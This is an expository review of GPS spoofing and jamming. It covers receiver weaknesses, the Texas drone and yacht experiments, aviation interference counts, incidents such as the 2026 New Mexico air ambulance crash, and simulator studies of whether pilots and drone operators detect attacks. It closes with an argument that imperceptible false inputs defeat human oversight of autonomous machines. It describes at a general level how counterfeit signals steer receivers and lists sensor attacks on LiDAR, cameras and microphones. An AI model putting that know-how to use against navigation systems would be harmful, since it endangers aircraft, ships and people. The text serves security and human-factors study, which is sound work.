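GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres above the ground. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 20 kilometres away could match a satellite's signal on arrival with about a millionth of the satellite's power. The format of the civil signals is public, and for most of their history the signals carried nothing to prove where they came from. Strohmeier, Figuet and Monstein (2025) argue that the combination of faint signals and missing authentication makes satellite navigation an easy target.

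Each satellite repeats a known code. The receiver slides its own copy of the code along until the two line up, which gives the signal's arrival time. An ordinary receiver does not measure the direction a signal comes from, so it can lock onto a stronger counterfeit that carries the same code. For each satellite *i*, the arrival time gives a measured distance

*ρ*<sub>*i*</sub> = |*x* − *s*<sub>*i*</sub>| + *cb*

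where *x* is the receiver's position, *s*<sub>*i*</sub> the satellite's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the error of the receiver's clock. The receiver looks for the *x* and *b* that best fit all the satellites at once. If the counterfeits arrive at times that fit some other place *x*′, the receiver reports *x*′, and its arithmetic is correct.

Aircraft receivers have a built-in check for faulty satellites. The receiver repeats the calculation several times, leaving out a different satellite each time. If one version fits much better than the others, the satellite missing from it is probably faulty. This check does not help when all the signals are false and agree on *x*′, because leaving one out does not change the result. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), from a network of people who work in international flight operations, points out that the check was not designed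 to protect against spoofing.

A receiver can also stay wrong after the false signals stop. Satellites broadcast data about their orbits, and a spoofed receiver may have stored false versions of this data. According to OPSGROUP, the receiver can appear to recover and then report false positions hours later, and only a full reset makes it reliable again. An overseer who sees a plausible position after an attack therefore cannot assume that the problem is over.

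### Two demonstrations from Texas

In June 2012, a University of Texas team tried to take control of a small drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the drone as an unmodified model of a kind that police forces use. Its ground controller commanded it to hover about 18 metres up, where it held its position automatically. From a hilltop 620 metres away, the researchers sent false signals that made the drone's receiver report a climb, and the autopilot compensated by making the drone descend.

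The drone measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height from GPS. But its software predicted each new height from the vertical speed that GPS reported, and only then corrected the prediction with the altimeter, so a false speed could still distort the height estimate.

Shepard and colleagues do not describe the ground controller's screen. If it displayed the autopilot's estimate, it would have shown the drone starting to rise and then returning to its hover, while anyone looking at the drone saw it fall. A safety pilot was on hand to stop the drone from drifting out of control.

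The team briefly controlled the drone in all three dimensions. To steer it precisely, however, an attacker would have to know its true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot would respond. The researchers write that an attacker with a spoofer can make a drone crash without difficulty, but that fine control is difficult.

A year later, Humphreys and two students tried a similar attack on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. According to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*, they sent false signals from the upper deck to the ship's two GPS antennas, about 30 miles off the Italian coast. No alarm went off. When the navigation system showed the ship off course, the crew corrected its heading, and each correction took it further from its intended course. The ship ended up on a parallel track hundreds of metres away.

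The electronic chart showed the yacht moving in a straight line, but its wake was clearly curved, and Humphreys said that everyone aboard could feel the ship turn. The crew therefore had evidence from outside the navigation system, but it was easy to explain away because a ship is supposed to turn when its crew corrects its course. People made the mistaken corrections on the yacht, whereas an autopilot made them in the survey drone.

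The researchers were on board by invitation, so the voyage did not test whether an unsuspecting crew would notice the attack. In Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*, Humphreys says the attack would also have worked from miles away, but the team did not test this. He also says ships are easier than drones to steer with false signals because an attacker can follow a ship on radar.

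The navigation consultant Tom Stansell said in that article that spoofing an aircraft was "close to impossible". Ten years later, large numbers of airliners began to report false positions. Stansell may have meant secretly steering an aircraft off course, which is much harder than disrupting its receiver.

### Norway's open-air test

Authorities tightly restrict the transmission of false navigation signals outdoors, so manufacturers have few chances to test their equipment against them. One is Jammertest, held each year on the Norwegian island of Andøya, north of the Arctic Circle. *Jammertest* (2026), a paper from the Norwegian agencies involved, calls it the world's largest open test of how well satellite navigation withstands interference. According to the European Space Agency's article *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*, mountains to the east contain the signals and open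 sea lies to the west.

The 2025 Jammertest drew 360 participants from 120 organisations, according to heise online's *ESA tests GNSS resilience during jamming test in the Arctic* (2025). u-blox, which makes receiver chips, lists the next one for 14 to 18 September 2026 on its page *Jammertest 2026*. The plan in GIM International's *Jammertest returns to Andøya for large-scale GNSS resilience trials* covered four test areas, one of them at a working airport. It included jamming, spoofing and meaconing, which means rebroadcasting genuine satellite signals.

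The head of Jammertest, Tomas Levin, told ESA that the goal is for every receiver to fail at some point. A failure there shows how a receiver breaks down, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use. Under ESA's *Testnor GNSS Interference Service*, a two-year project that began in September 2026, a Norwegian company is to record the interference at Jammertest so that developers can test equipment against it elsewhere.

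A demonstration from the 2024 event shows how an independent check can work. TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026) reports that researchers gradually moved a test site's reported position out into the Norwegian Sea. (The headline combines this with a separate demonstration in which a rescue helicopter appeared to fly in tight loops.) Anyone looking at the map could see that the position was false, but not that the receiver's time was also wrong. The researchers found the time error by comparing the affected clock with another that got its time by optical fibre from a receiver outside the test area.

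### Counting interference in the air

Two figures for interference with aircraft circulate widely, often with the wrong source. One is a count of 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, and the other is an estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) attributes both to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency.

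The first figure, a count of incident reports, comes from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body for airlines. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) gives the count, which Jehad Faqir, one of IATA's regional safety heads, prepared for an ICAO meeting in Doha. The second figure comes from OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 volunteers. They used data from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company SkAI Data Services, which look for false positions among the GPS positions that aircraft broadcast.

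IATA also collects data from aircraft recorders. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses these to calculate how often aircraft lose the GPS signal. The main counts measure quite different things:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faqir | Reports of jamming | Jan 2023 – Sept 2024 | 25,756 |
| Faqir | Reports of spoofing | Jan 2023 – Sept 2024 | 10,497 |
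| Faqir | Recorded losses of GPS signal | Jan 2023 – Sept 2024 | 998,073 |
| OPSGROUP | Spoofed flights, estimated from broadcasts | 15 July – 15 Aug 2024 | 41,000 |
| SkAI Data Services | Spoofed flights it identified | 2024 | Over 310,000 |
| IATA | Recorded losses per 1,000 flights | 2023, 2024, 2025 | 39.9, 56.1, 57.1 |

Faqir's data show 0.77 reports of interference per 1,000 flights and almost 80 recorded signal losses per 1,000 flights, about a hundred times as many. This suggests that the 36,253 reports cover a small part of the interference that occurred. The share is not necessarily 1%, because one flight can lose the signal several times, the two datasets cover different flights, and solar storms or faulty equipment can also cause a loss.

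The rate of almost 80 is also well above IATA's annual rates for 2023 and 2024, although it comes from the same recording programme. Neither document explains the difference, so comparisons are safer within one series. In the annual series, the rate of signal loss rose by 41% from 2023 to 2024 but by only 2% in 2025, so interference seems to have levelled off at a high rate, though the 2025 figure is provisional. Later in 2026, Careen's presentation for IATA, *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, put the increase in the number of signal losses since 2023 at 60%.

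None of these rates measures spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may never lose the signal. IATA writes that its recording programme is still developing a measure for spoofing, so the largest dataset has the least information about the kind of attack that is hardest to notice.

The best figures for spoofing therefore come from aircraft broadcasts. They show a rise from about 300 spoofed flights a day in January 2024 to about 1,500 in August. OPSGROUP calls this a 500% increase, but it is 400%. SkAI's founder, Benoit Figuet, more recently told ABC 17 News that interference affects around 900 flights a day. That figure does not separate spoofing from jamming, so it does not show how much spoofing has declined since 2024.

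Figures for 2025 are also uncertain. *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping* (Barodzka, 2026) cites more than 1,500 affected flights a day in 2025, but also over 122,000 in the first four months of that year, which is only about 1,000 a day.

### What the counts miss

Aircraft broadcasts reveal spoofing mainly when the position error is large. Lo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, explain that both their Stanford website and the SkAI website check for jumps that no airliner could make, such as a sudden move to an airport hundreds of kilometres away. A false position that drifted slowly, as the yacht's did, might never produce such a jump. OPSGROUP also warns that the true number of spoofed flights could be significantly higher than its estimate.

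The method also needs aircraft overhead and volunteers with receivers on the ground. For a short time in April and May 2025, Lo and colleagues detected no spoofing along the border between India and Pakistan. The two countries were fighting in the air at the time, and the likeliest explanation is that airliners were avoiding the area. A blank patch on an interference map can therefore mean that the area is free of interference or that it is too dangerous to fly over. Barodzka adds that people wrongly assume these maps show conditions on the ground.

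### Airliners as bystanders

OPSGROUP attributes nearly all the false signals that reach airliners to military units near conflict zones, which use spoofing against drones, missiles and ships. It found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civil aircraft.

The false tracks suggest that the signals were aimed at drones. Over Russia, Lo and colleagues found airliners that appeared to fly in circles several kilometres across, at around the speed of a long-range attack drone and far too slowly for a jet. Over Myanmar, the circles were only 60 to 400 metres across, which suggests to the researchers that the targets were small commercial drones of the kind that opposition forces fly there. These are inferences from the tracks, since nobody has published what the people running the transmitters intended.

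The evidence is more direct for one source in the Black Sea. In August 2024, Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig that it said Russian forces were using for spoofing. OPSGROUP reports that spoofing in the area then fell significantly, according to data from two companies.

Airline pilots often notice that something is wrong because the error is so large. The aircraft's clock may change, or the map may show the aircraft in another country. OPSGROUP published a cockpit photograph from an aircraft that was cruising normally while its GPS data gave a ground speed of zero. But IATA notes that spoofing sometimes produces no warning in the cockpit.

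Spoofing can also set off false warnings. Faqir counted 15,023 ground-proximity warnings recorded during cruise, when an airliner is normally far above any terrain. The OPSGROUP volunteers worry about these alerts more than any other effect of spoofing, because crews may learn to ignore the system meant to keep them from flying into a mountain.

Loss of the signal can be serious too. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reports that a Boeing 787 aborted two landings in July 2024, one at 50 feet above the ground, after losing GPS. Still, according to a 2024 conference paper for ICAO, spoofing often affects flight safety more than jamming does.

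### Individual cases

The best-known claim that a drone was captured by spoofing has little evidence behind it. In December 2011, Iran obtained an American RQ-170 surveillance drone with only minor damage. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators and then used false GPS signals to make it land in the wrong place. Shepard and colleagues call the claim "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. Some experts suggested that the drone might have fallen back on civil signals, but how Iran obtained it remains unconfirmed.

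A light show over Hong Kong's Victoria Harbour in October 2018 is a more plausible case, though of jamming rather than false signals. Dozens of drones fell into the water, and the Hong Kong Tourism Board, which organised the show, blamed interference with their GPS signals. Many drones failed at once, which fits that explanation. But the explanation came from the organiser rather than an independent investigator, so jamming is probable but unconfirmed.

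Recent ship accidents are harder to judge because interference is so common where they happened. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, and the maritime data company Windward attributed the grounding to GPS interference. A month later, the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz while many ships in the area were reporting false positions, but the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry blamed a navigational misjudgement aboard one of the ships. Interference near an accident may not have caused it, because crews can also navigate by radar and by sight.

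The jamming before an air ambulance crash in New Mexico on 14 May 2026 is much better documented. A Beechcraft King Air was flying from Roswell to Ruidoso to collect a patient when it hit the Capitan Mountains, killing two pilots and two nurses. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) confirms that the American military was jamming GPS in the area and that a notice had warned pilots to expect it.

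About eight minutes after take-off, the crew told air traffic control that they had lost GPS and needed a heading. Three other aircraft reported losing it too. A supervisor asked the military to stop jamming, and the flight's position broadcasts, which had become patchy, returned to normal at 00:07. A minute later, the crew said they could see Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them to approach by sight. At about 00:10, the supervisor told the military that it could resume jamming. The aircraft hit the mountains roughly five minutes later, on a clear but moonless night.

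The jamming disrupted the crew's navigation and changed their route, but by the time of the crash they had chosen to fly by sight. It is unclear whether working GPS would have warned them of the mountains. A tracking device on board recorded GPS positions until the end, so the jamming did not affect every receiver on the aircraft equally.

The NTSB stated in August that it had not yet determined the probable cause of the crash "or any contributing factors", as Stars and Stripes (2026) reported, but some accounts go further. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says the preliminary report confirmed that jamming may have contributed to the loss of navigation. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) calls it the first NTSB report to treat jamming as a factor.

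In *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, Funk (2026) expects the final report in 2027 and cites experts who believe the pilots should have been able to land safely without GPS. The journalist Graham Warwick uses the crash to criticise American regulators in Aviation Week's podcast *GPS Spoofing And Jamming* (2026).

Humphreys, who has taken part in tests at White Sands, thinks the military was probably jamming to protect civil aircraft. Some tests there involve spoofing, and the Radionavigation Laboratory reports that the Army surrounds them with jammers so that no civil receiver picks up the false signals. If he is right, the Army judged it safer for pilots to have no position than a false one.

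### From crewed aircraft and ships to autonomous machines

Drones, delivery robots and self-driving cars use the same satellite signals as airliners, so the physical weakness carries over directly. How often they encounter interference does not. An aircraft at height *h* can receive signals from a transmitter on the ground up to a distance of about

*d* = √(2*Rh*)

where *R* is the Earth's radius. For an airliner at 10,000 metres, this is about 357 kilometres. It is 36 kilometres for a drone at 100 metres and less than 4 for a robot with an antenna one metre above the ground, and hills and buildings shorten these distances further. An airliner therefore flies through interference that most machines below it never receive, although a ground robot close to a jammer could lose its signal while every aircraft overhead is unaffected.

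Humphreys describes the technology in certified aircraft receivers as more than a decade old and heavily reliant on a single GPS frequency. A new delivery robot may have a receiver that uses several satellite systems, which could make simple interference less effective. But an airliner can also use inertial navigation and ground-based radio beacons, while a small drone may have only a cheap inertial sensor that drifts within minutes.

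There is little public data on the machines that military spoofers target. Attack drones do not broadcast their positions for volunteers to collect, and armies rarely publish their losses. The field data show that real transmitters can deceive receivers in flight over large areas, but not what share of the targeted drones crash, turn back or carry on.

After the first wave of spoofing over Iraq in 2023, some airliners could no longer navigate by themselves, and air traffic controllers gave their crews headings to fly. The King Air's crew asked for the same help. Controllers could give these headings because they had information from outside the aircraft. A remote supervisor whose map shows only the position the drone reports cannot give it a correct heading, even after realising that the position is false.

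## Experiments on whether human operators notice

The operator of the survey drone could have discovered the false position by checking whether the camera picture and the map showed the same place. Researchers at Duke University tested how well people do this. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) and *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) analyse the results. (A UAV is an unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone.) This experiment is the most relevant one for people who supervise robots from a distance, because most of the others put pilots in a simulated cockpit.

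### Checking a drone's camera against its map

Thirty-six people, aged 19 to 34, each supervised simulated drones in two 18-minute sessions, with three drones in one and six in the other. The drones flew themselves to their targets, where participants counted road intersections in the camera image. Between targets, participants had to keep the drones out of hazard areas that appeared and disappeared at random.

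Each participant received 15 alarms, each a message warning that a particular drone might be under attack. Eight were real and seven were false. In a real attack, the drone turned at least 30 degrees off course 10 to 20 seconds before the alarm, while the map showed the false position that its GPS receiver reported. The camera always showed the ground actually below the drone. Participants could steer the drone towards a landmark before deciding whether it was under attack. If they thought it was, they took control and sent it home.

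Participants judged 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms correctly, whereas random guessing would average 50% on both. In 65% of the sessions, the participant got more than 80% of the alarms right. They had practised with the simulator but had no special training in detecting attacks. Still, 12 of the 36 participants (33%) lost at least one drone through a wrong judgement. The published figure is 17%, which matches 12 divided by the 72 sessions.

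Supervising six drones instead of three led to much more damage from hazard areas but did not measurably affect how well people judged the alarms. People who spent longer counting intersections judged the alarms less well, as did people who took longer over the alarms (a correlation of −0.375). The team saw this as a reason to encourage early decisions. But people probably take longer over hard cases and also misjudge them more often, so hurrying people might not help.

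Elfar and colleagues report that participants compared road patterns in 59% of 641 location checks. When they did, they were wrong 15% of the time. They were wrong slightly more often when they used changes in terrain, such as a coastline (20%), or distinctive buildings (19%). The map had many recognisable features, so people would probably do worse over the survey drone's wheat fields.

The same team used the results to plan routes over places that people would be unlikely to confuse. In a small follow-up test, participants saw a target and two other places and chose the one that looked less like the target. Participants with enough time tended to choose places on the planned safe route, but those with a tight time limit showed no clear preference and said they had not had time to inspect one of the pictures.

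Zhu and colleagues studied the order of participants' actions in the main experiment and inferred two dominant strategies for detecting attacks. The strategies did not differ significantly in accuracy, but an experiment with 36 people could easily have missed a modest difference.

The experiment left out the hardest part of the survey drone operator's task, which was to become suspicious in the first place. Alarms, standing in for an automatic detection system, indicated when to look and at which drone. The experiment therefore did not examine two known problems, that people often overlook changes in a scene and that their attention fades during a long watch. The attacks also sent the drones sharply off course. A slow drift like that of the yacht in the Mediterranean would have left the camera picture and the map in closer agreement.

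### What an operator's verdict is worth

Slightly more than half of the alarms in the Duke experiment were real. In ordinary use, the share might be far smaller, and this changes how far anyone should believe an operator who says that a drone is under attack. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *s* the share of real attacks that operators recognise, and *c* the share of false alarms that they recognise. The probability that a verdict of "attacked" is right is then

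*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

The top line counts real attacks that operators recognise, and the bottom line adds the false alarms that they mistake for attacks. With the accuracies from the experiment, *s* = 0.78 and *c* = 0.84, the results are:

| Share of alarms that are real | "Attacked" is right | "False alarm" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (the experiment) | 85% | 77% |
| 10% | 35% | 97% |
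| 1% | 5% | 99.7% |

Counting cases shows why the figure drops from 85% to 5%. Suppose 10,000 alarms sound and 100 are real. The operators recognise 78 of the real attacks, but they also mistake 16% of the 9,900 false alarms, or 1,584, for attacks. Only 78 of their 1,662 verdicts of "attacked" are therefore right, about 5%, and they send home about 20 drones that were not under attack for each one that was.

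The operators in the bottom row are just as skilled as those in the top row. When one alarm in a hundred is real, a verdict of "attacked" would be right half the time only if operators mistook fewer than 1% of false alarms for attacks, about a twentieth of the rate in the experiment. Their verdict still raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 5%. That could justify a closer look and, for a drone taking photographs, might even justify a flight home that is probably unnecessary.

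The 1% is an illustration. The share of alarms that are real may be large near a conflict zone, where many aircraft receive false satellite signals, and close to zero over quiet farmland. The calculation also assumes that people would judge alarms the same way however rarely alarms are real, but research on false alarms suggests that they would not.

*Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) reviews research showing that people who experience many false alarms become slower and more reluctant to respond to real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. A high workload makes the effect stronger. In some studies, but not others, the distrust also spread to other functions of the same system. An operator who has grown tired of false alarms would send fewer drones home unnecessarily but would also miss more real attacks.

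### Safety systems that pilots switched off

An attacker can cause false alarms on purpose. *A View from the Cockpit*, a 2020 conference paper by Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, describes how 30 professional pilots responded when this happened in a simulator. All of them were flying the Airbus A320 or had recently moved from it to a larger Airbus. Each pilot flew alone, first on a practice flight and then on three flights with a different attack each time. The researchers made the simulator behave as if an attacker were transmitting radio signals, without transmitting any themselves.

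The first attack affected the ground-proximity warning system, which measures the aircraft's height by radar. Shortly before landing, it issued a warning to pull up although the aircraft was at a safe height. Twenty pilots broke off the landing, and many said they had done so automatically because procedure required it. The other ten landed, and seven of them had recognised the warning as false, in most cases with the help of good weather.

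When the warning came again on the next approach, 11 of the remaining 20 pilots switched the system off, and one more did so on a third approach. None of these 12 would have trusted it later in the flight.

Another attack made the collision avoidance system detect aircraft that did not exist. This system instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and they have to follow the instruction within seconds. Some participants said they normally received one such instruction a year at most, but the attack triggered them repeatedly, which one pilot described as "crying wolf". Pilots obeyed an average of 4.5 instructions before they reduced the system to a setting that only reports nearby traffic, and 11 pilots eventually switched it off. Two flew back to their departure airport.

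*Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that pilots switched off the attacked safety system in 38% of cases. The later counts for the two warning systems give the same share, 23 of 60 cases.

The pilots had good reasons for what they did. Each collision alert called for an abrupt climb or descent, which could injure passengers or bring the aircraft close to real traffic, and dealing with the alerts left less time for the rest of the flight. A warning that sounds whether or not anything is there also gives no information. But a pilot who has switched off the system gets no warning of a real mountain or aircraft. The attack can therefore make a flight less safe even when the pilot correctly recognises the alarms as false. The OPSGROUP volunteers feared the same effect from false terrain warnings near conflict zones.

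Gontar and colleagues also measured changes in trust. They compared pilots who experienced a simulated attack on their navigation with pilots who did not. On one of their flights, an air traffic controller warned both groups that their aircraft might have been attacked, which was a false alarm for the second group. Pilots under attack reported a heavier workload and less trust in the system, looked at their basic flying instruments less, and flew less well. The warning seemed to reduce several of these effects, even though the researchers had deliberately kept it vague.

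A missing alert may do more harm than a false one. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019), 32 Air Force officers carried out eight missions with an unmanned ground vehicle and an automatic aid, called a sentinel, that was supposed to detect cyber-attacks. When the sentinel raised a false alert, the researchers rated 95.3% of the officers' responses as highly desirable. When it missed an attack, the officers grew more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. The researchers rated 17.2% of these responses as less desirable and a further 21.9% as relying too much on the sentinel.

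The more suspicious the officers were, the worse they and the sentinel performed together, probably because the most confusing missions both raised suspicion and hurt performance. Gay's 2017 dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, found that alerts alone did not make officers suspicious but could prompt them to search more widely for information. The officers handled false alerts better than the participants at Duke did, but the two results are hard to compare because Gay and colleagues rated the quality of responses and studied cyber-attacks in general, not just false sensor signals.

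### When no alarm sounds

The remaining attack in the study by Smith and colleagues produced no alarm, and the approach looked normal inside the cockpit. The attack affected the glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the start of the runway. The false beam had the normal angle but led to the far end of the runway, so an aircraft that followed it might not have had enough room left to stop.

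Twenty-six of the 30 pilots broke off their first approach, at about 930 feet on average, with little more than a minute left before touchdown. The other four also noticed they were too high, but they could see the runway and corrected their path by eye. Many pilots said the problem became obvious only when they saw the lights beside the runway, which show red if an aircraft is too low and white if it is too high. They added that in bad weather they would have had much less to check the beam against.

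These pilots knew they were in a study of cyber-attacks, though not which systems the researchers would attack or when. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest that they may have been unusually alert. However, the missing co-pilot and unfamiliar controls probably made the flights harder, and 26 of the 30 pilots felt at least somewhat limited by the set-up. Smith and colleagues also summarise earlier trials by Buch and others, who put several attacks on navigation and flight management into a single simulated flight. The crews identified most of the attacks but missed some.

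*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) studied how pilots respond to false satellite navigation signals. Thirty student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida flew a simulated Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft, through three scenarios. The researchers switched off all backup systems and alarms and left out air traffic control, so the pilot was the only safeguard.

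In the first scenario, the main flight display showed a false distance, time and course, intended to send the pilot to the wrong one of two airports in Fort Myers. In the second, set in poor visibility, a false course led towards the wrong runway at Tampa and the display showed too high a speed. In the third, the displayed speed fell to zero shortly after take-off.

On average, the students responded to the false readings after 46.7 seconds. An aircraft flying at 100 knots covers about 2.4 kilometres in that time. Beginners took an average of 52 seconds, and the most experienced group took 42. Durieux and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but their published test cannot rule out chance. Their statistic, 221.90, is exactly the result of comparing the three group numbers (1, 2 and 3) with the three average times. That comparison does not account for how the pilots differed.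 Experience may well help, but the study had only seven beginners.

Students who responded did not always understand the problem. In every scenario, all the students seem to have assumed at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Some followed procedures for the wrong fault, and some lost control of the situation, for example by diving steeply to regain speed they had never lost. The more experienced students were more likely to radio for help when they were unsure.

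The misdiagnosis may be a result of the experiment's set-up, although the researchers treat it as a sign that pilots know too little about spoofing. In the second and third scenarios, they falsified the indicated airspeed, which an aircraft normally measures from the pressure of the oncoming air. A false GPS signal would change the ground speed reading but not normally the airspeed, so a student who saw the airspeed fall to zero had good reason to suspect a broken airspeed indicator. The study counted that belief as part of a failure when the student also followed the wrong procedure and ignored correct readings elsewhere. Ignoring those readings was a mistake, but the misdiagnosis is weak evidence of how pilots would interpret actual spoofing.

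The first scenario is closer to a real attack, but it was easier for the pilots because the simulator could not falsify the map on the second screen, which kept showing the aircraft's true position and path. Anyone who compared the screens could see that they did not match. When a receiver is picking up false signals, the map usually shows the false position too, as it did for the survey drone's operator. Durieux and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate map influenced the pilots' decisions and limited the number of errors.

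They also looked for biases in the students' thinking and most often found confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A single analyst judged from the students' behaviour whether each bias was present, using unvalidated categories. The researchers call these results exploratory and say they do not establish that the biases were present. An observer also watched the students' eyes and timed their gaze with a stopwatch. These rough measurements suggest that the students spent about 71% of their attention on the main flight data.

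### Noticing a problem and suspecting an attack

Gontar and colleagues describe a model by Grazioli that explains why people can notice a false reading without recognising an attack. In the model, a person sees something that conflicts with what they expected, thinks of possible explanations, tests each one against what they know, and combines those that survive into an overall judgement. If they never consider that someone might be falsifying the readings, more careful testing will not help, because the right explanation is not among those they test.

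This fits the student pilots, who noticed that something was wrong but first assumed that an instrument was broken. *Examining Pilot Response to Cybersecurity Events on the Flight Deck*, which combined a questionnaire with a simulator study, likewise distinguishes between knowing that an attack is possible and being able to detect and respond to one. A wrong diagnosis does not always matter, since many of the airline pilots treated the false glideslope as faulty equipment and landed safely by another method. But a fault usually follows a known pattern and does not adapt to what the pilot does, whereas an attacker may falsify another instrument next.

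Air traffic controllers face a similar problem when someone feeds false aircraft data into their displays. Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, gave eight experienced Swedish controllers a practice run in a simulator, followed by two measured runs. The attacks included aircraft that stood still in the air, intermittently broadcast a false altitude or had an exact duplicate. The controllers received a short briefing before the first measured run and watched a training video before the second.

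The controllers' average score rose from −391 to −199, and seven of the eight improved. The scores can show improvement but not what share of attacks the controllers found, so a negative average does not mean they missed most of them. Hagl and colleagues gave fewer points for finding an attack that controllers often found, and took off more points for missing it. Gains and losses therefore cancel out on average even if everyone answers promptly, and late answers or wrong guesses then push the average below zero.

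The improvement could have come from the video, from practice or from both, because no group practised without the video. The controllers' average confidence that they had correctly identified malicious aircraft stayed low. On a scale from 0 to 4, it was 1.0 after the first measured run and 1.9 after the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. One controller said it was hard to stay vigilant at work for something that almost never happens.

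### Contradictions between sources

No participant in these experiments detected a false signal directly. In the studies that describe their setup in most detail, researchers changed what a simulator displayed, and participants found the problem by comparing the display with something else.

| Study | What was false | What could reveal it | Prompt to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elfar and colleagues | A drone's position on the map | The drone's camera picture | An alarm for a particular drone |
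| Smith and colleagues | Terrain and traffic warnings, the glideslope | The view outside, air traffic control | Pilots knew the study was about cyber-attacks |
| Durieux and colleagues | Course, distance and speed | The map and standby instruments | None |
| Hagl and colleagues | Data about other aircraft | Strange behaviour on the display | A briefing on the kinds of attack |

People did best when the second source of information was easy to read and they had a reason to look at it. The lights beside the runway revealed the false glideslope to pilots who had followed it for some time without concern. Some pilots recognised that the phantom aircraft were false partly because air traffic control could not see them. At Duke, an alarm drew attention to an unfalsified camera picture. The student pilots had an accurate map or working standby instruments, but nothing prompted them to check these,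 and they concentrated on the main display.

The controllers had less information because their simulator lacked some of the tools they use at work. They had to judge whether an aircraft's behaviour made sense, which is possible when it appears to stop in mid-air but much harder when the false data are plausible. None of these experiments measured how often people notice a plausible false reading that no other source contradicts.

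### Signals that nobody has tested with people

All of this evidence except the ground-vehicle study comes from aviation. Aviation authorities in France and Israel have also run an experiment with ASL Airlines France to examine, according to the French authority, DGAC, whether pilots need cybersecurity training. Pilots and controllers regularly train for rare emergencies, and pilots have standby instruments and written procedures. Someone supervising delivery robots may have neither the training nor the instruments, so these results could easily be too optimistic for other machines.

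No published experiment appears to have tested whether people notice any of the following:

- false laser pulses that create or remove objects in a LiDAR's view;
- infrared light that changes how a camera-based program reads a sign;
- ultrasound or laser light that puts commands into a robot's microphone;
- sound that disturbs the inertial sensors of a drone or robot;
- electromagnetic interference with a robot's cameras or wiring;
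- false radar or ultrasonic echoes aimed at a road vehicle.

The ground-proximity experiment simulated a false radar reading, but only as a spoken warning to an airline pilot. In the experiments with subtly altered photographs, participants did not supervise a machine.

Judging by the road tests by Sato and colleagues, the attacks on LiDAR may leave a driver about three seconds to respond, much less time than the pilots had. The student pilots took more than 40 seconds, but their task was too different for this figure to predict what a driver would do. A driver watching the road would also have a much clearer contradiction to react to.

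## What oversight can achieve when the inputs are imperceptible

The need for a second source, which ran through the experiments with human operators, is part of a more general argument about overseeing machines that sense what people cannot:

1. To reduce a risk, an overseer needs enough knowledge of the situation as well as the power to intervene.
2. Overseers of embodied agents often get that knowledge through the agent's own sensors.
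3. A false signal that people cannot perceive can therefore mislead the agent and its overseer at the same time.
4. A harmful action can then look correct, so the overseer has no reason to stop it.

Each step holds only under certain conditions, and the main objections point to cases where those conditions fail.

### Knowledge and power

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) defend the first step in detail in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take reducing risk to be the purpose of oversight and conclude that an effective overseer needs four things. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or the effects of what it does. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would help. The third is self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive. The fourth is fitting intentions,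 which means wanting to prevent the harm.

A stop button gives a factory worker causal power over a robot. Suppose a false LiDAR signal hides a colleague from the robot, and the worker's screen also shows an empty floor. The button still works, but the worker doesn't know to press it.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for what happens. By that standard, an operator misled by a false signal may bear little responsibility for failing to stop the machine. *Don't blame me* (2026) similarly reports that participants in a drone-oversight experiment who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

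*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists spotting malicious manipulation among an overseer's tasks. According to the paper, success in finding errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. Training can improve the overseer and better controls can improve the interventions, but the overseer will still miss an error that leaves no trace they can perceive.

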